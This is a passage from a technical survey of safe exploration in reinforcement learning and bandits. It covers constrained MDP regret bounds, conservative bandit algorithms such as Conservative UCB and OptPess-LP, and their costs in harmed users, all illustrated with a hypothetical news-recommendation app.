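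In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens outside hand-made examples. They ran a standard Lagrangian method on a simulated random task with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The method kept breaking the limit throughout the run. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the oscillations but did not make them smaller. The researchers had deliberately made reward conflict with safety, because otherwise the method could easily satisfy the limit without oscillating. The same conflict exists in a product whose most engaging content is also its most harmful.

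The problem is still current. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a common Lagrangian method oscillates on a task with only two actions. They note that the usual guarantees cover a *mixture policy*, which stores every policy from training and picks one at random. For the news app, the harm to readers would depend heavily on how often the app picks. If it picked a new policy from the five-week cycle for each session, it would harm 5% of readers every week. If it picked once and kept that policy, it would have a one-in-five chance of harming 13% of readers every week from then on.

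Lu and colleagues give a method whose final policy comes within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the best permitted one, after a number of updates that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. The method eventually removes the oscillation. However, this bound measures the computation needed to reach a good policy, not the total harm users would experience during training.

### Bounds without cancellation

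An algorithm can avoid the oscillation by not using a penalty. Two of the four algorithms in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* instead solve the constrained problem again in every episode. They assign each action the lowest cost that is plausible given the data, then compute the best policy that would meet the limit if those costs were correct. Such an algorithm can choose a mixture directly, such as showing health stories in one session out of five.

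The algorithm violates the limit because it is optimistic. It treats an untested article as harmless, so it shows the article and uses the results to correct its estimate. After $n$ trials the error in an estimated harm rate is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the sum $1+1/\sqrt{2}+\dots+1/\sqrt{K}$ is about $2\sqrt{K}$. The paper accordingly proves that the positive-part sum grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$, assuming only that some policy meets the limit.

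This algorithm is impractical for large systems because in each episode it must solve a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, which has at least one variable for every combination of state, action and step. The other two algorithms in the paper are Lagrangian and need much less computation, but the paper bounds only their plain sums and leaves open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

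Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer with an algorithm that adds a penalty proportional to the square of the excess. Small excesses add little penalty and large ones add much more, so a mixture close to the limit can beat both extremes. The positive-part sum again grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$. However, the team must already have a strictly safe policy and know its slack, or at least a lower bound on it.

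The algorithm begins by running that safe policy alone for a fixed number of episodes. This phase causes no violations but gives up reward, and halving the slack can make it four times as long. If the news app's only known safe policy harmed 4.9% of readers, the algorithm might run that policy for a very long time before learning began. The optimisation inside each later episode is also harder than in an ordinary Lagrangian method.

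Müller and colleagues (2024) kept the updates that need little computation but changed the objective. They added a bonus for policies that spread their choices over several actions, and a term that pulls the weight towards zero. The bonus keeps the policy from showing only one kind of article, so the share of health stories can change gradually as the weight moves, and the swings die down. A strictly safe policy has to exist, and the theorem's step size depends on its slack, but the team doesn't need to have the policy itself. The bound on the positive-part sum is much weaker, growing as $K^{0.93}$.

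In the simulation, this version settled while the standard method kept oscillating. Its settings were tuned by experiment because those from the paper's theorem would have needed many more episodes to show the benefit.

Later that year Stradi and colleagues brought the rate for a computationally efficient Lagrangian method back down to about $\sqrt{K}$. Their penalty weight has only two values: zero if the policy meets the limit according to an optimistic estimate, and otherwise a value high enough that no policy can gain by violating the limit. For a one-step task with a single constraint, the higher value is 2 divided by the largest slack any policy can achieve. If local reporting, with its slack of 0.02, were the safest thing the news app could show, the weight would jump to 100. The algorithm has to be given that slack in advance, so the better rate again requires knowing how safe the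 safest option is.

### What a square-root bound means in harmed readers

Theorists call a total *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode shrinks to zero. Suppose the news app has a bound of exactly $\sqrt{K}$ on its positive-part sum, where $K$ is the number of sessions.

| Sessions | Harms the limit allows | Further harms the bound allows | Further harms per session |
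|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Later readers face less risk than early ones, but the total number of people harmed beyond the limit can keep rising for as long as the app learns. If the app's total violations equalled the bound throughout, the first 1% of the 100 million sessions would contain 10% of the excess harm.

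The same bound limits how often the app can be far over the limit. Müller and colleagues (2023) point out that if the excesses add up to at most $\sqrt{K}$, no more than $\sqrt{K}/\epsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\epsilon$ or more. After a million sessions, at most 100,000, or 10%, could have come from policies at least a percentage point over the limit. After 100 million, the share is at most 1%. A bound on the plain sum does not limit this, because half of the episodes could be unsafe while the other half offset them and keep the total at zero.

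Halving the allowed excess per session takes four times as many sessions under a bound of $\sqrt{K}$, and about 20,000 times as many under a bound of $K^{0.93}$. The second bound proves that violations can't continue at the same rate for ever, which earlier work had not shown for this kind of algorithm, but the improvement it guarantees is too slow for any product team to plan around.

Real bounds also have a multiplier in front, which papers often leave out of their summaries. In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, the main term for the linear-programming method is $\sqrt{S\mathcal{N}H^4K}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $\mathcal{N}$ the largest number of states that can follow any one action, and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. If the version of the app with ten articles per session has 100 states, any of which can follow any other, the term is $10{,}000\sqrt{K}$,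 or ten million after a million sessions. A million sessions of ten articles can't contain more than ten million harms, so for about the app's first ten weeks, the proven bound would be no lower than the largest possible number of harms. Actual harm might be far lower, but the team would have to measure it.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the $\sqrt{K}$ can't be removed altogether: for any learning algorithm, there is some task on which either the lost reward or the violation is at least of that order. An algorithm that avoids violations entirely must therefore give up reward on such tasks.

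### Averaging over people

All these sums average the cost over readers before comparing it with the limit, so they don't show whether the same readers are harmed repeatedly. Suppose the small app has 1,000 readers who each open it once a week, and its policy harms the same 2% of them every time and never harms the rest. The mean cost is 0.02, well within the limit of 0.05. The positive-part sum is zero every week, and the plain sum falls by 30 a week, which can offset later violations. But the same 20 people are each harmed 52 times a year. If the same amount of harm fell on readers at random, each of the 1,000 would be harmed about once a year on average.

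With $N$ readers who visit equally often, and $C_i(\pi)$ for the expected cost to reader $i$, a limit on the population average and a limit per person are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i(\pi)\le d\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_i(\pi)\le d\ \text{ for every reader } i.$$

The policy above meets the first but breaks the second, because each of the 20 readers has a cost of 1, 20 times the limit. Preventing safe weeks from offsetting bad ones doesn't help these readers, because the offset occurs between people within the same week.

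A limit per person is harder to check. To be 95% confident that one reader's risk is below 5%, the team would need to observe 59 sessions without harm to that reader, which takes more than a year at one session a week. The team could instead pool readers who seem alike and limit the harm to each group, but only if it knows which traits make someone vulnerable. If the app can identify the 20 readers, it can show them something else, and the other 980 lose nothing. Otherwise, the team can protect them only by withdrawing the harmful articles from everybody.

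## Conservative bandits

A *conservative bandit* algorithm tries an uncertain action only after it has built up enough surplus reward over the baseline policy to cover the worst result, whereas a Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after a policy has broken the limit. The conservative bandit's limit is also of a different kind, a floor on total reward. At every point during learning, the total across all users must be at least nearly as high as the baseline policy would have achieved.

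Wu, Shariff and colleagues introduced the idea in *Conservative Bandits* (2016). They describe a fictional company whose manager wants to learn which website content earns the most, but can't afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point. Standard bandit algorithms experiment most at the start, when they have the least data. The manager could run A/B tests on a tenth of the traffic, but would then have to decide when to stop. Telling two similar options apart may take too long, and stopping early gives up the possible improvement. Wu and colleagues mention dialogue systems and educational games as other products whose designers may fear that poor trial strategies would do more harm than good.

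### The floor and the budget

The setting is a *multi-armed bandit*, which is a contextual bandit without any information about the reader. The system chooses among the baseline, with a mean reward of $\mu_0$, and $K$ alternatives whose means it does not know. If $\mu_{I_s}$ is the mean reward of the option it shows in session $s$, the requirement is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every session } t .$$

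$\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the baseline's reward that the team is willing to give up. The *budget* is the left side minus the right side, and the system violates the floor when the budget falls below zero. Good sessions offset bad ones, as in the plain sum of violations, but they have to come first because the floor applies at every $t$.

Each session with the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, and each session with an option that satisfies nobody subtracts $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$. The news app's old ranking has a mean of 0.5, so with $\alpha=0.1$ these amounts are 0.05 and 0.45.

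### Conservative UCB, step by step

The algorithm can't calculate the true budget, because it doesn't know the alternatives' means. *Conservative UCB* uses a cautious estimate instead. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", and the ordinary UCB algorithm always shows the option with the highest plausible mean. In each session, the conservative version does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the mean of each alternative. The lower end is never below 0, because mean rewards can't be negative, and an untried option starts there.
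2. It picks the candidate that ordinary UCB would show, the option whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. It calculates the budget that would remain after showing the candidate, assuming that every alternative is only as good as the lower end of its interval.
4. If the result is zero or more, it shows the candidate. Otherwise it shows the baseline.

In symbols, with $J_t$ for the candidate and $\lambda_i(t)$ for the current lower end for option $i$ (for the baseline, $\lambda_0=\mu_0$), the quantity in step 3 is

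$$\xi_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\lambda_{I_s}(t)+\lambda_{J_t}(t)-(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t .$$

On the news app with $\alpha=0.1$, the first twenty sessions go like this:

| Session | Shown | Reward the app can count on so far | Floor so far | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old ranking | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 9 | Old ranking | 4.50 | 4.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | Untried article | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 11 | Old ranking | 5.00 | 4.95 | 0.05 |
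| 19 | Old ranking | 9.00 | 8.55 | 0.45 |
| 20 | Untried article | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

With $\alpha=0.01$, each baseline session adds only 0.005 to the reserve and a trial may use up 0.495, so the first trial comes at session 100. One satisfied reader is weak evidence, so an article's lower bound stays at zero for many trials, and during that time a fraction $\alpha$ of sessions goes to exploration.

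Exploration speeds up once the lower bounds rise. The formula applies an article's current lower bound to all its earlier showings, so when the evidence for an article improves, the algorithm recovers budget it set aside for past trials. Suppose the alternatives are health stories, at 0.65, and local reporting, at 0.55. The team uses the simpler of the paper's two confidence intervals and accepts a 1% chance of failure. If the observed averages matched the true ones, the app would show the old ranking about 2,750 times, all within roughly its first 3,700 sessions, and then stop using it. At 100,000 sessions a week, those sessions would take about six hours. With $\alpha=0.01$, the app would show the old ranking about 39,000 times over nearly three days.

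### What the floor costs

Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Conservative UCB stays above the floor in every session and its regret after $n$ sessions is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL}+\frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. Ordinary UCB already pays the first term. The second is the price of the floor, and $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 20 for the news app at $\alpha=0.1$ and 200 at $\alpha=0.01$. Because this term is added and hardly grows, its effect per session fades over a long run.

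A more detailed version of the bound shows when the floor is cheap. Let $\Delta_0$ be the gap between the baseline and the best option, $\Delta_i$ the same gap for alternative $i$, and $m_i$ the larger of $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_0-\Delta_i$. The main part of the extra regret is then at most

$$\frac{6L\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0}\Big(\frac{1}{m_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{m_K}\Big).$$

This is small when the baseline is almost the best option and the alternatives are clearly worse, because the algorithm discards them quickly and loses little by falling back on the baseline. For the news app at $\alpha=0.1$, it comes to about 24,000 satisfied readers lost over the first 100,000 sessions. Never exploring would lose only 15,000, and the idealised run above loses about 400 through its baseline sessions. The theorem is much better for describing how the loss scales than for predicting the loss in a first week.

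No algorithm can avoid a penalty of this kind altogether. The paper proves that if an algorithm's expected total reward meets the floor whatever the alternatives are worth, then for some set of alternatives its expected regret is at least of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ or $\sqrt{Kn}$, whichever is larger. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and a baseline mean that is not too close to 0 or 1. Conservative UCB's worst-case regret is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The proof needs the floor to hold only at the end of the run, so a team that checked only then could not get a better worst-case rate.

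The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call *BudgetFirst*, shows only the baseline until the budget covers the worst total loss that ordinary UCB could incur over the whole run, then switches to UCB. If that loss were 4,000 satisfied readers over a million sessions, the news app would have to run the old ranking for $4{,}000/0.05=80{,}000$ sessions before its first trial. For a run of 100 million sessions, it would need about 800,000, which would take eight weeks. BudgetFirst multiplies the usual regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term to it.

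Wu and colleagues tested Conservative UCB on simulated rewards. The baseline had a mean of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three others had 0.4. Each result was an average over about 4,000 runs. With $\alpha=0.1$, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB, and a version that had to learn the baseline's mean did only slightly worse. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm that controls the total only for the final round, had low regret because it could explore early, but it fell below the floor in the early rounds. The timing of the check therefore matters in practice, although it does not change the worst-case rate.

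### Using what the system knows about readers and articles

Conservative UCB learns about each option separately, which is impractical for an app with thousands of articles. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each combination of reader and article by a list of numbers, called features, and assumes that the mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone, so showing one article gives information about every article with similar features.

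CLUCB keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the data. It picks the article that would do best under the most favourable weights in the set, then checks whether total reward would stay above the required floor under the least favourable. If so, it shows that article, and otherwise it shows the baseline's choice. CLUCB provably falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times, however long it runs, so the reward lost to caution eventually stops growing. But the bound on that number grows with the square of the number of features, and the guarantee depends on expected reward being a weighted sum of those features.

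In practice CLUCB often stays with the baseline for much longer than necessary. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, traced this to the estimate of the budget. In their simulation, a conservative algorithm given the true budget had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB. The floor itself therefore added little regret, and most of the extra regret came from overly pessimistic lower bounds.

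They changed CLUCB in two ways. Their version starts from the rewards it has collected and subtracts a margin for luck, instead of recalculating the worst case for every past choice. It also picks the most promising of all the options that pass the budget check, whereas CLUCB checks only its top choice and shows the baseline if that fails. They call the result CLUCB2, a name Kazerouni and colleagues had already used for a version of CLUCB that learns the baseline's reward. In a simulation with ten options, the two changes together cut regret by more than 51% on the least favourable of the 70 random problems they generated.

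A weighted sum is too simple for many products. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) replaces it with a neural network that predicts the outcome of each option. The algorithm usually chooses the option with the best prediction, and it chooses each other option less often the further its prediction falls below the best. The budget check is difficult because nobody has a reliable confidence interval for each of a network's predictions, so the algorithm adds up the predictions and includes a margin based on how large the network's total error can be. It meets the floor with high probability, and the floor adds regret of order $K\log T/\alpha$ over $T$ rounds. However, the proof requires a very wide network, and the experiments used one with 100 units per layer.

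### Checking only at set times

Because a manager may look at the figures only every few days, Garcelon and colleagues also studied a floor that applies only every $T$ sessions. Between checks, the total may fall below the floor as long as showing the baseline until the next check would bring it back up.

With $\alpha=0.1$ and a check every 1,000 sessions, the news app could begin with 100 untried articles in a row. Even if all of them failed, the next 900 baseline sessions would build a surplus of 45 over the floor, exactly offsetting the shortfall from the failures. The original rule would permit the same number of complete failures, but spread out to every tenth session. When the checks are far enough apart, the floor adds nothing to the regret bound. This helps the company but doesn't protect readers between checks, who may see one failed article after another. The check dates also have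 to be predictable. If they are completely arbitrary, the algorithm must be as conservative in every session as under the original rule.

### Spending the budget on one person

The whole system shares one budget, so the sessions that build it up and the sessions that use it may involve different people. After a week of showing only local reporting, the news app could count on a surplus of about 7,000, enough to cover more than 15,000 complete failures in a row. If a new kind of article then arrived, the app could run every trial on the same few readers and still meet the floor.

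The reward floor can instead apply to every session. In *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020) require the expected reward of each choice to be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's, with recommender systems and clinical trials in mind. Surplus reward from earlier rounds can't offset a later shortfall, so the algorithm learns by making small random changes to the baseline's action until it knows enough to pick other actions that are certain to meet the floor. They prove that it needs these altered baseline actions only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, compared with a bound of about $\sqrt{T}$ for the earlier method.

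Their method assumes that actions can be blended. A doctor can alter a dose slightly, but an app can't show nine-tenths of one article and one-tenth of another. The closest it can come is to give each reader a 10% chance of getting an untried article, which keeps the expected reward at 0.45 or more even if the article satisfies nobody. Every reader then faces the same small risk, but some still get the bad article. Moradipari and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that a per-round floor prevents harm to any single patient, because a treatment with a good expected outcome can still hurt the patient who receives it.

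In a bandit, a bad session doesn't affect how well the baseline does in the next one. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when one person's episode has several steps, a bad policy may lead to a state from which even the baseline can't recover good performance. If a tutoring system has confused a student with three badly chosen exercises, for example, going back to the usual lesson plan may not help straight away.

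*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sets a minimum expected reward for every episode. Its algorithm, StepMix, mixes the baseline with a more exploratory policy, whose share grows as far as a cautious estimate of the episode's reward permits. The constraint still adds a separate term to the regret, proportional to $\Delta_0/\kappa^2$, where $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy and $\kappa$ is the shortfall the team tolerates in an episode. When the minimum applies to cumulative reward instead, the best possible term is proportional to $\Delta_0/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$. With a gap of 0.15 and a tolerated shortfall of 0.05, the per-episode minimum makes this term four times as large. A team that doesn't know its baseline exactly can start StepMix from a policy learned from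 a large enough log of safe behaviour.

In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) consider medical treatment, where an episode may be one patient. They object that existing methods put all their exploration into one episode at a time, so they give each patient a separate allowance, $\eta$, for losses relative to the baseline. At each step, the algorithm estimates how much worse its action is than the baseline's and adds that loss to the patient's total. A better action later in the episode doesn't cancel an earlier loss. Once a cautious estimate of the total passes $\eta/2$, the patient gets the baseline treatment for the rest of the episode.

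If exploration began on the first day for every patient, the allowance would usually run out early and the algorithm would learn nothing about the later stages of an illness. Xu and colleagues solve this by combining parts of several episodes. The algorithm records the state in which it stopped exploring, follows the baseline for the next patient until they reach that state, and then resumes exploring. Together, several patients provide one complete exploratory course of treatment, and regret grows at about the same rate as without the allowance.

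Two of the assumptions limit where this works. The first is that no single action uses up more than half the allowance. That is plausible when the worst action is recommending a dull article, but not when a reply could lead someone in crisis to hurt themselves. The second is that every state can be reached from every other within half an episode on average. This fails when a patient dies or a reader deletes the app, because neither returns to an earlier state.

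A news app could also give each reader a budget that grows only with their own visits. At $\alpha=0.1$, each reader would see an untried article on at most one visit in ten. One-time visitors, who gain nothing from what the app learns, would never see one. But the app would learn only from regular readers, who may react differently from newcomers.

### Reward is not safety

On the news app, Conservative UCB would stay above its floor throughout and eventually show health stories in nearly every session. These stories satisfy 65% of readers, so each showing adds 0.20 to the budget. They also harm 13% of readers, which the algorithm doesn't take into account. If a team relied on the floor, the guarantee would hold while the harm rate stayed at nearly three times its limit indefinitely.

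A floor on reward serves a different purpose from a limit on harm. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that conservative exploration restricts the learning algorithm, while a constrained Markov decision process restricts the optimal policy, using signals that may be unrelated to the reward.

The floor could instead apply to a different quantity. Moradipari and colleagues extend their method to a constraint with its own unknown weights, if the system observes the constrained quantity after each action. The news app could set a floor on the share of readers who come to no harm. It would have to choose $\alpha$ carefully, because a tolerance that seems modest for satisfaction can be far too large for a rare harm. Suppose the old ranking harms 4% of readers and leaves 96% unharmed. With $\alpha=0.1$, the floor would be 86.4% unharmed,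 and health stories, at 87%, would pass. The team would need $\alpha=0.01$ to keep harm just under 5%.

Stating the limit in terms of cost avoids this problem. Deb and colleagues require the total cost to stay below $(1+\alpha)$ times the baseline's, so if the cost were harm, a tolerance of 10% would allow a harm rate of 4.4% against a baseline of 4%. But their algorithm minimises the same cost that it limits and has no other signal, so it would learn to avoid harm and ignore whether readers were satisfied. Optimising one quantity while limiting another throughout learning requires methods designed for a separate cost.

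### A harmful baseline

All these algorithms treat the baseline as the safe choice and return to it when the alternatives are uncertain. If the baseline is harmful, being more cautious causes more harm. In the variant of the news app where the old ranking harms 8% of readers, suppose the only new option is local reporting, which harms 3%. On the same assumptions as before, Conservative UCB would show the old ranking about 2,650 times with $\alpha=0.1$ and about 55,000 times with $\alpha=0.01$. Compared with showing local reporting in those sessions, this would harm about 130 more readers at the looser setting and about 2,800 more at the stricter one.

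A partial remedy is to replace the fallback as evidence comes in. Xu and colleagues update it after every episode, so once the algorithm has found a better treatment, it must use that one or something only slightly worse. Wu and colleagues suggest falling back on the option with the highest lower bound on reward. They expect this to work better in practice but argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor. Both remedies define "better" by reward, so they would help here only because local reporting happens to satisfy more readers as well as harming fewer.

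### Changing tastes

The main theorems assume that each option's mean reward stays the same. Suppose readers tire of the health stories after 100,000 sessions, and the share satisfied falls from 65% to 30%. The running average for these stories would take another 40,000 showings to fall to local reporting's 0.55. The floor wouldn't prevent those showings, because the earlier sessions had built up a budget of 20,000 and the showings would use only 6,000 of it.

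Wu and colleagues offer a version for rewards that change arbitrarily, even if an adversary picks them to do the most damage. It counts the rewards the system actually receives and shows the baseline whenever a complete failure in the next session could break the floor. Its penalty is larger, proportional to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 400 for the news app instead of 20. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce it. This version still assumes that the baseline earns the same reward every time, which may not hold because readers who tire of health stories may tire of the old ranking too.

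A conservative bandit keeps the surplus it has built up from past successes. A team could cap that surplus or count only the past week's sessions. Either change would shorten a period of poor results, but Wu and colleagues' regret bounds would no longer apply as they stand, because the algorithm would be different.

### Tests on simulated and real data

Most of the evidence comes from simulations that match the theory's assumptions. Kazerouni and colleagues generated 100 options with four random features each, used the tenth best as the baseline and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The ordinary algorithm fell below the floor in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small, and CLUCB never did. Li and colleagues also used synthetic problems. Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated treatment of sepsis and HIV. It learned about as efficiently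 as existing methods, with far fewer violations of the per-patient limit.

Garcelon and colleagues came closest to testing on real users. They took 19,181 people's ratings of 40 jokes from the public Jester dataset and simulated new users whose tastes matched those of people in the data. With $\alpha=0.01$, their algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB. However, each simulated user was shown jokes from the same set of 40 for 100,000 rounds and never got bored or left. The experiment therefore tests how fast the algorithm learns fixed tastes, but not the loss of customers that the paper gives as a reason for caution.

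Deb and colleagues tested their algorithms on public classification datasets, including one on mushrooms and one of clothing images, which they describe as real-world data. They turned each dataset into a bandit problem by treating every possible label as an option, with a cost of 0.01 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one. The baseline always chose the same label. Their algorithms stayed within the limit, while the same methods without the safety check often broke it. They tuned the amount of exploration by trying up to seven settings on each problem, which a live product could not do without exposing users to each setting.

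None of these tests ran on live traffic, where the results would be harder to judge. In a simulation, researchers know the true mean of every option, so they can tell exactly when the total fell below the floor. In a live test, a company would have to keep a random share of its users on the old policy to learn what that policy would have earned, or estimate it from logs.

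## Limits on a separate cost, and what zero violation requires

*OptPess-LP*, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, treats harm as a separate cost instead of setting a floor on reward. It keeps every policy it uses within the cost limit, even while it is learning. The name refers to its optimistic estimates of reward, its pessimistic estimates of cost, and the linear program it solves in each episode.

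### How OptPess-LP chooses a policy

The team gives the algorithm a policy $\pi_0$ that it already knows to be strictly safe, together with that policy's expected cost $c_0$. With $d$ as the limit, the slack is $d-c_0$. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It works out from past episodes the average reward and cost of each action in each state, and how often each action led to each next state.
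2. It adds a margin for uncertainty to every reward estimate. The margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried the action, so actions with little data look attractive.
3. It adds a margin of the same shape to every cost estimate, so actions with little data also look dangerous.
4. It finds all policies that would meet the limit even if the raised costs were correct. These form the *pessimistic safe set*.
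5. It uses the policy in that set with the highest optimistic reward and records what happens.

At first the cost margins are so wide that even $\pi_0$ looks unsafe, and the set may be empty. The algorithm then falls back on $\pi_0$. If $C_k^{+}(\pi)$ is the pessimistic cost of policy $\pi$ in episode $k$, the policies it may choose from are

$$\Pi_k=\begin{cases}\{\pi_0\} & \text{if } C_k^{+}(\pi_0)\ge \tfrac{1}{2}(d+c_0),\\[2pt] \{\pi: C_k^{+}(\pi)\le d\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

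Exploration begins once the pessimistic cost of $\pi_0$ falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, policies that differ slightly from $\pi_0$ also qualify.

Suppose the app's old ranking harms 4% of readers, which leaves a slack of one percentage point. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the team knows this rate exactly. Nobody has tried the health stories, so the pessimistic assumption is that they harm everyone who sees them. If the app shows them in a share $x$ of sessions and the old ranking in the rest, it meets the limit as long as $0.04(1-x)+x\le 0.05$. The share can therefore be about 1%, and it rises as the evidence improves:

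| Highest plausible harm rate of health stories | Shown in the other sessions | Largest permitted share of health stories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Old ranking (4% harm) | 1.0% |
| 50% | Old ranking | 2.2% |
| 20% | Old ranking | 6.3% |
| 13% | Old ranking | 11.1% |
| 13% | Local reporting (3% harm) | 20% |

A share of 1% gives about 1,000 trials in the first week, which would harm about 130 readers and bring total harm that week to 4.1%. That many trials can rule out a harm rate above about 18% with 99% confidence, so the share can grow quickly. In the last row, the app has also learned that local reporting is safer than the old ranking, which doubles the slack and brings the app to the best permitted policy. The penalty method reached its safe policy only after four weeks of 13% harm.

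### The guarantee and the role of slack

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy OptPess-LP uses has an expected cost within the limit. On the same runs, its regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{(d-c_0)^2,\;d-c_0\}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. Zero violation does not mean zero harm, because the limit itself allows some.

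Halving the slack doubles the first term of the bound and, when the slack is below 1, quadruples the second. The second term comes mostly from the opening phase, in which the algorithm can use only $\pi_0$. The app would show only the old ranking for about 38 weeks, assuming the paper's margins, three kinds of article including the old ranking, a year of sessions and $\delta=0.01$. If the old ranking harmed 3% of readers instead of 4%, this phase would last just under ten weeks. The phase is long partly because OptPess-LP estimates the old ranking's cost from new data, although the team has already supplied it.

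The first term grows because the best permitted policy usually lies right at the limit, and a pessimistic estimate puts it outside the safe set. The algorithm therefore has to approach it through mixtures with $\pi_0$. The proof works only if the optimistic rewards are high enough to make up for what these mixtures lose, which requires a larger reward margin when there is less slack. On the news app, with a slack of one percentage point, the reward margin for an article shown a million times would still be almost 4, although no article can earn more than 1. The app would then mainly choose the articles it had shown least. A team could use smaller margins, but the theorem would no longer apply.

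Some of this added regret is unavoidable. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, cite a lower bound on regret for bandits of order $1/\xi^2$ or $\sqrt{AK}$, whichever is larger, where $\xi$ is the slack. The main term in the regret of existing safe algorithms is of order $\sqrt{K}/\xi$. Whether a better algorithm could remove the slack from that term is an open question.

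### Bounded violation and tightened limits

*OptPess-PrimalDual*, the second algorithm in the same paper, is for a team that knows how low a cost some policy can achieve but not which policy it is. It is a Lagrangian method that aims for a stricter limit than the real one, $d-\epsilon_k$ in episode $k$, where the margin $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Like other Lagrangian methods, it avoids the linear program.

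The algorithm's cost estimates are optimistic, so it can break the limit in the early episodes. Later, the margin makes its policies safer than necessary. Liu and colleagues prove that the total violation stays below a constant however long the algorithm runs, with regret of about the same order as for OptPess-LP. But they measure the total by the plain sum, and the proof relies on the margins adding up to order $\sqrt{K}$ to cancel a violation term that grows at the same rate.

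The constant can also be very large. If the news app's team knew only that a harm rate of 3% was achievable, the margin would take about 20 million sessions, or nearly four years, to fall to half the slack. The proof allows for the largest possible violation in every session until then. Actual violations might be far smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee that for the app's first readers.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) tightens the limit by a fixed margin $\kappa$ and solves the resulting problem approximately, with $\kappa$ chosen to be larger than the remaining error. If the news app tightened its limit from 5% to 4.5%, the best mixture would contain 15% health stories instead of 20% and satisfy 56.5% of readers instead of 57%. The number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon$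 of the best possible reward grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $1/\epsilon^5$ for the earlier method cited in the paper.

The "zero violation" in the title applies to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, and only in expectation over runs. The guarantee doesn't cover the samples used to find that policy. Bai and colleagues assume a *generative model*, which lets the algorithm sample the outcome of any action in any state. A simulator can provide this, but on a live app each sample would mean showing an article to a reader. The algorithm also draws a fixed share of its samples evenly from all combinations of state and action, so it would keep showing readers the most harmful kind of article until the end of training.

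In the experiment, a simulated queue with room for five customers, the margin kept both constraints satisfied and barely reduced reward. This is good evidence for tightening the limit before training in a simulator, but no evidence that training on live users would be safe for them.

### Why zero violation needs prior knowledge

Suppose that a new app has two kinds of article, A and B, and a 5% limit on harm. In one possible world, A harms 1% of readers and B harms 20%. In another, the figures are the other way round. Before the first session the learner has no data, so it has to make the same choice in both worlds. If it shows A with probability $p$, its expected harm is

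$$0.01p+0.20(1-p)\quad\text{in one world and}\quad 0.20p+0.01(1-p)\quad\text{in the other.}$$

These add up to 0.21 for every $p$, so in at least one world the expected harm is 10.5% or more, over twice the limit. Picking $p$ at random doesn't help, because every value breaks the limit in at least one world, so in one of the two worlds the chance of a violation is at least a half. No algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid violations with 99% probability here, because it may already have broken the limit in the first session.

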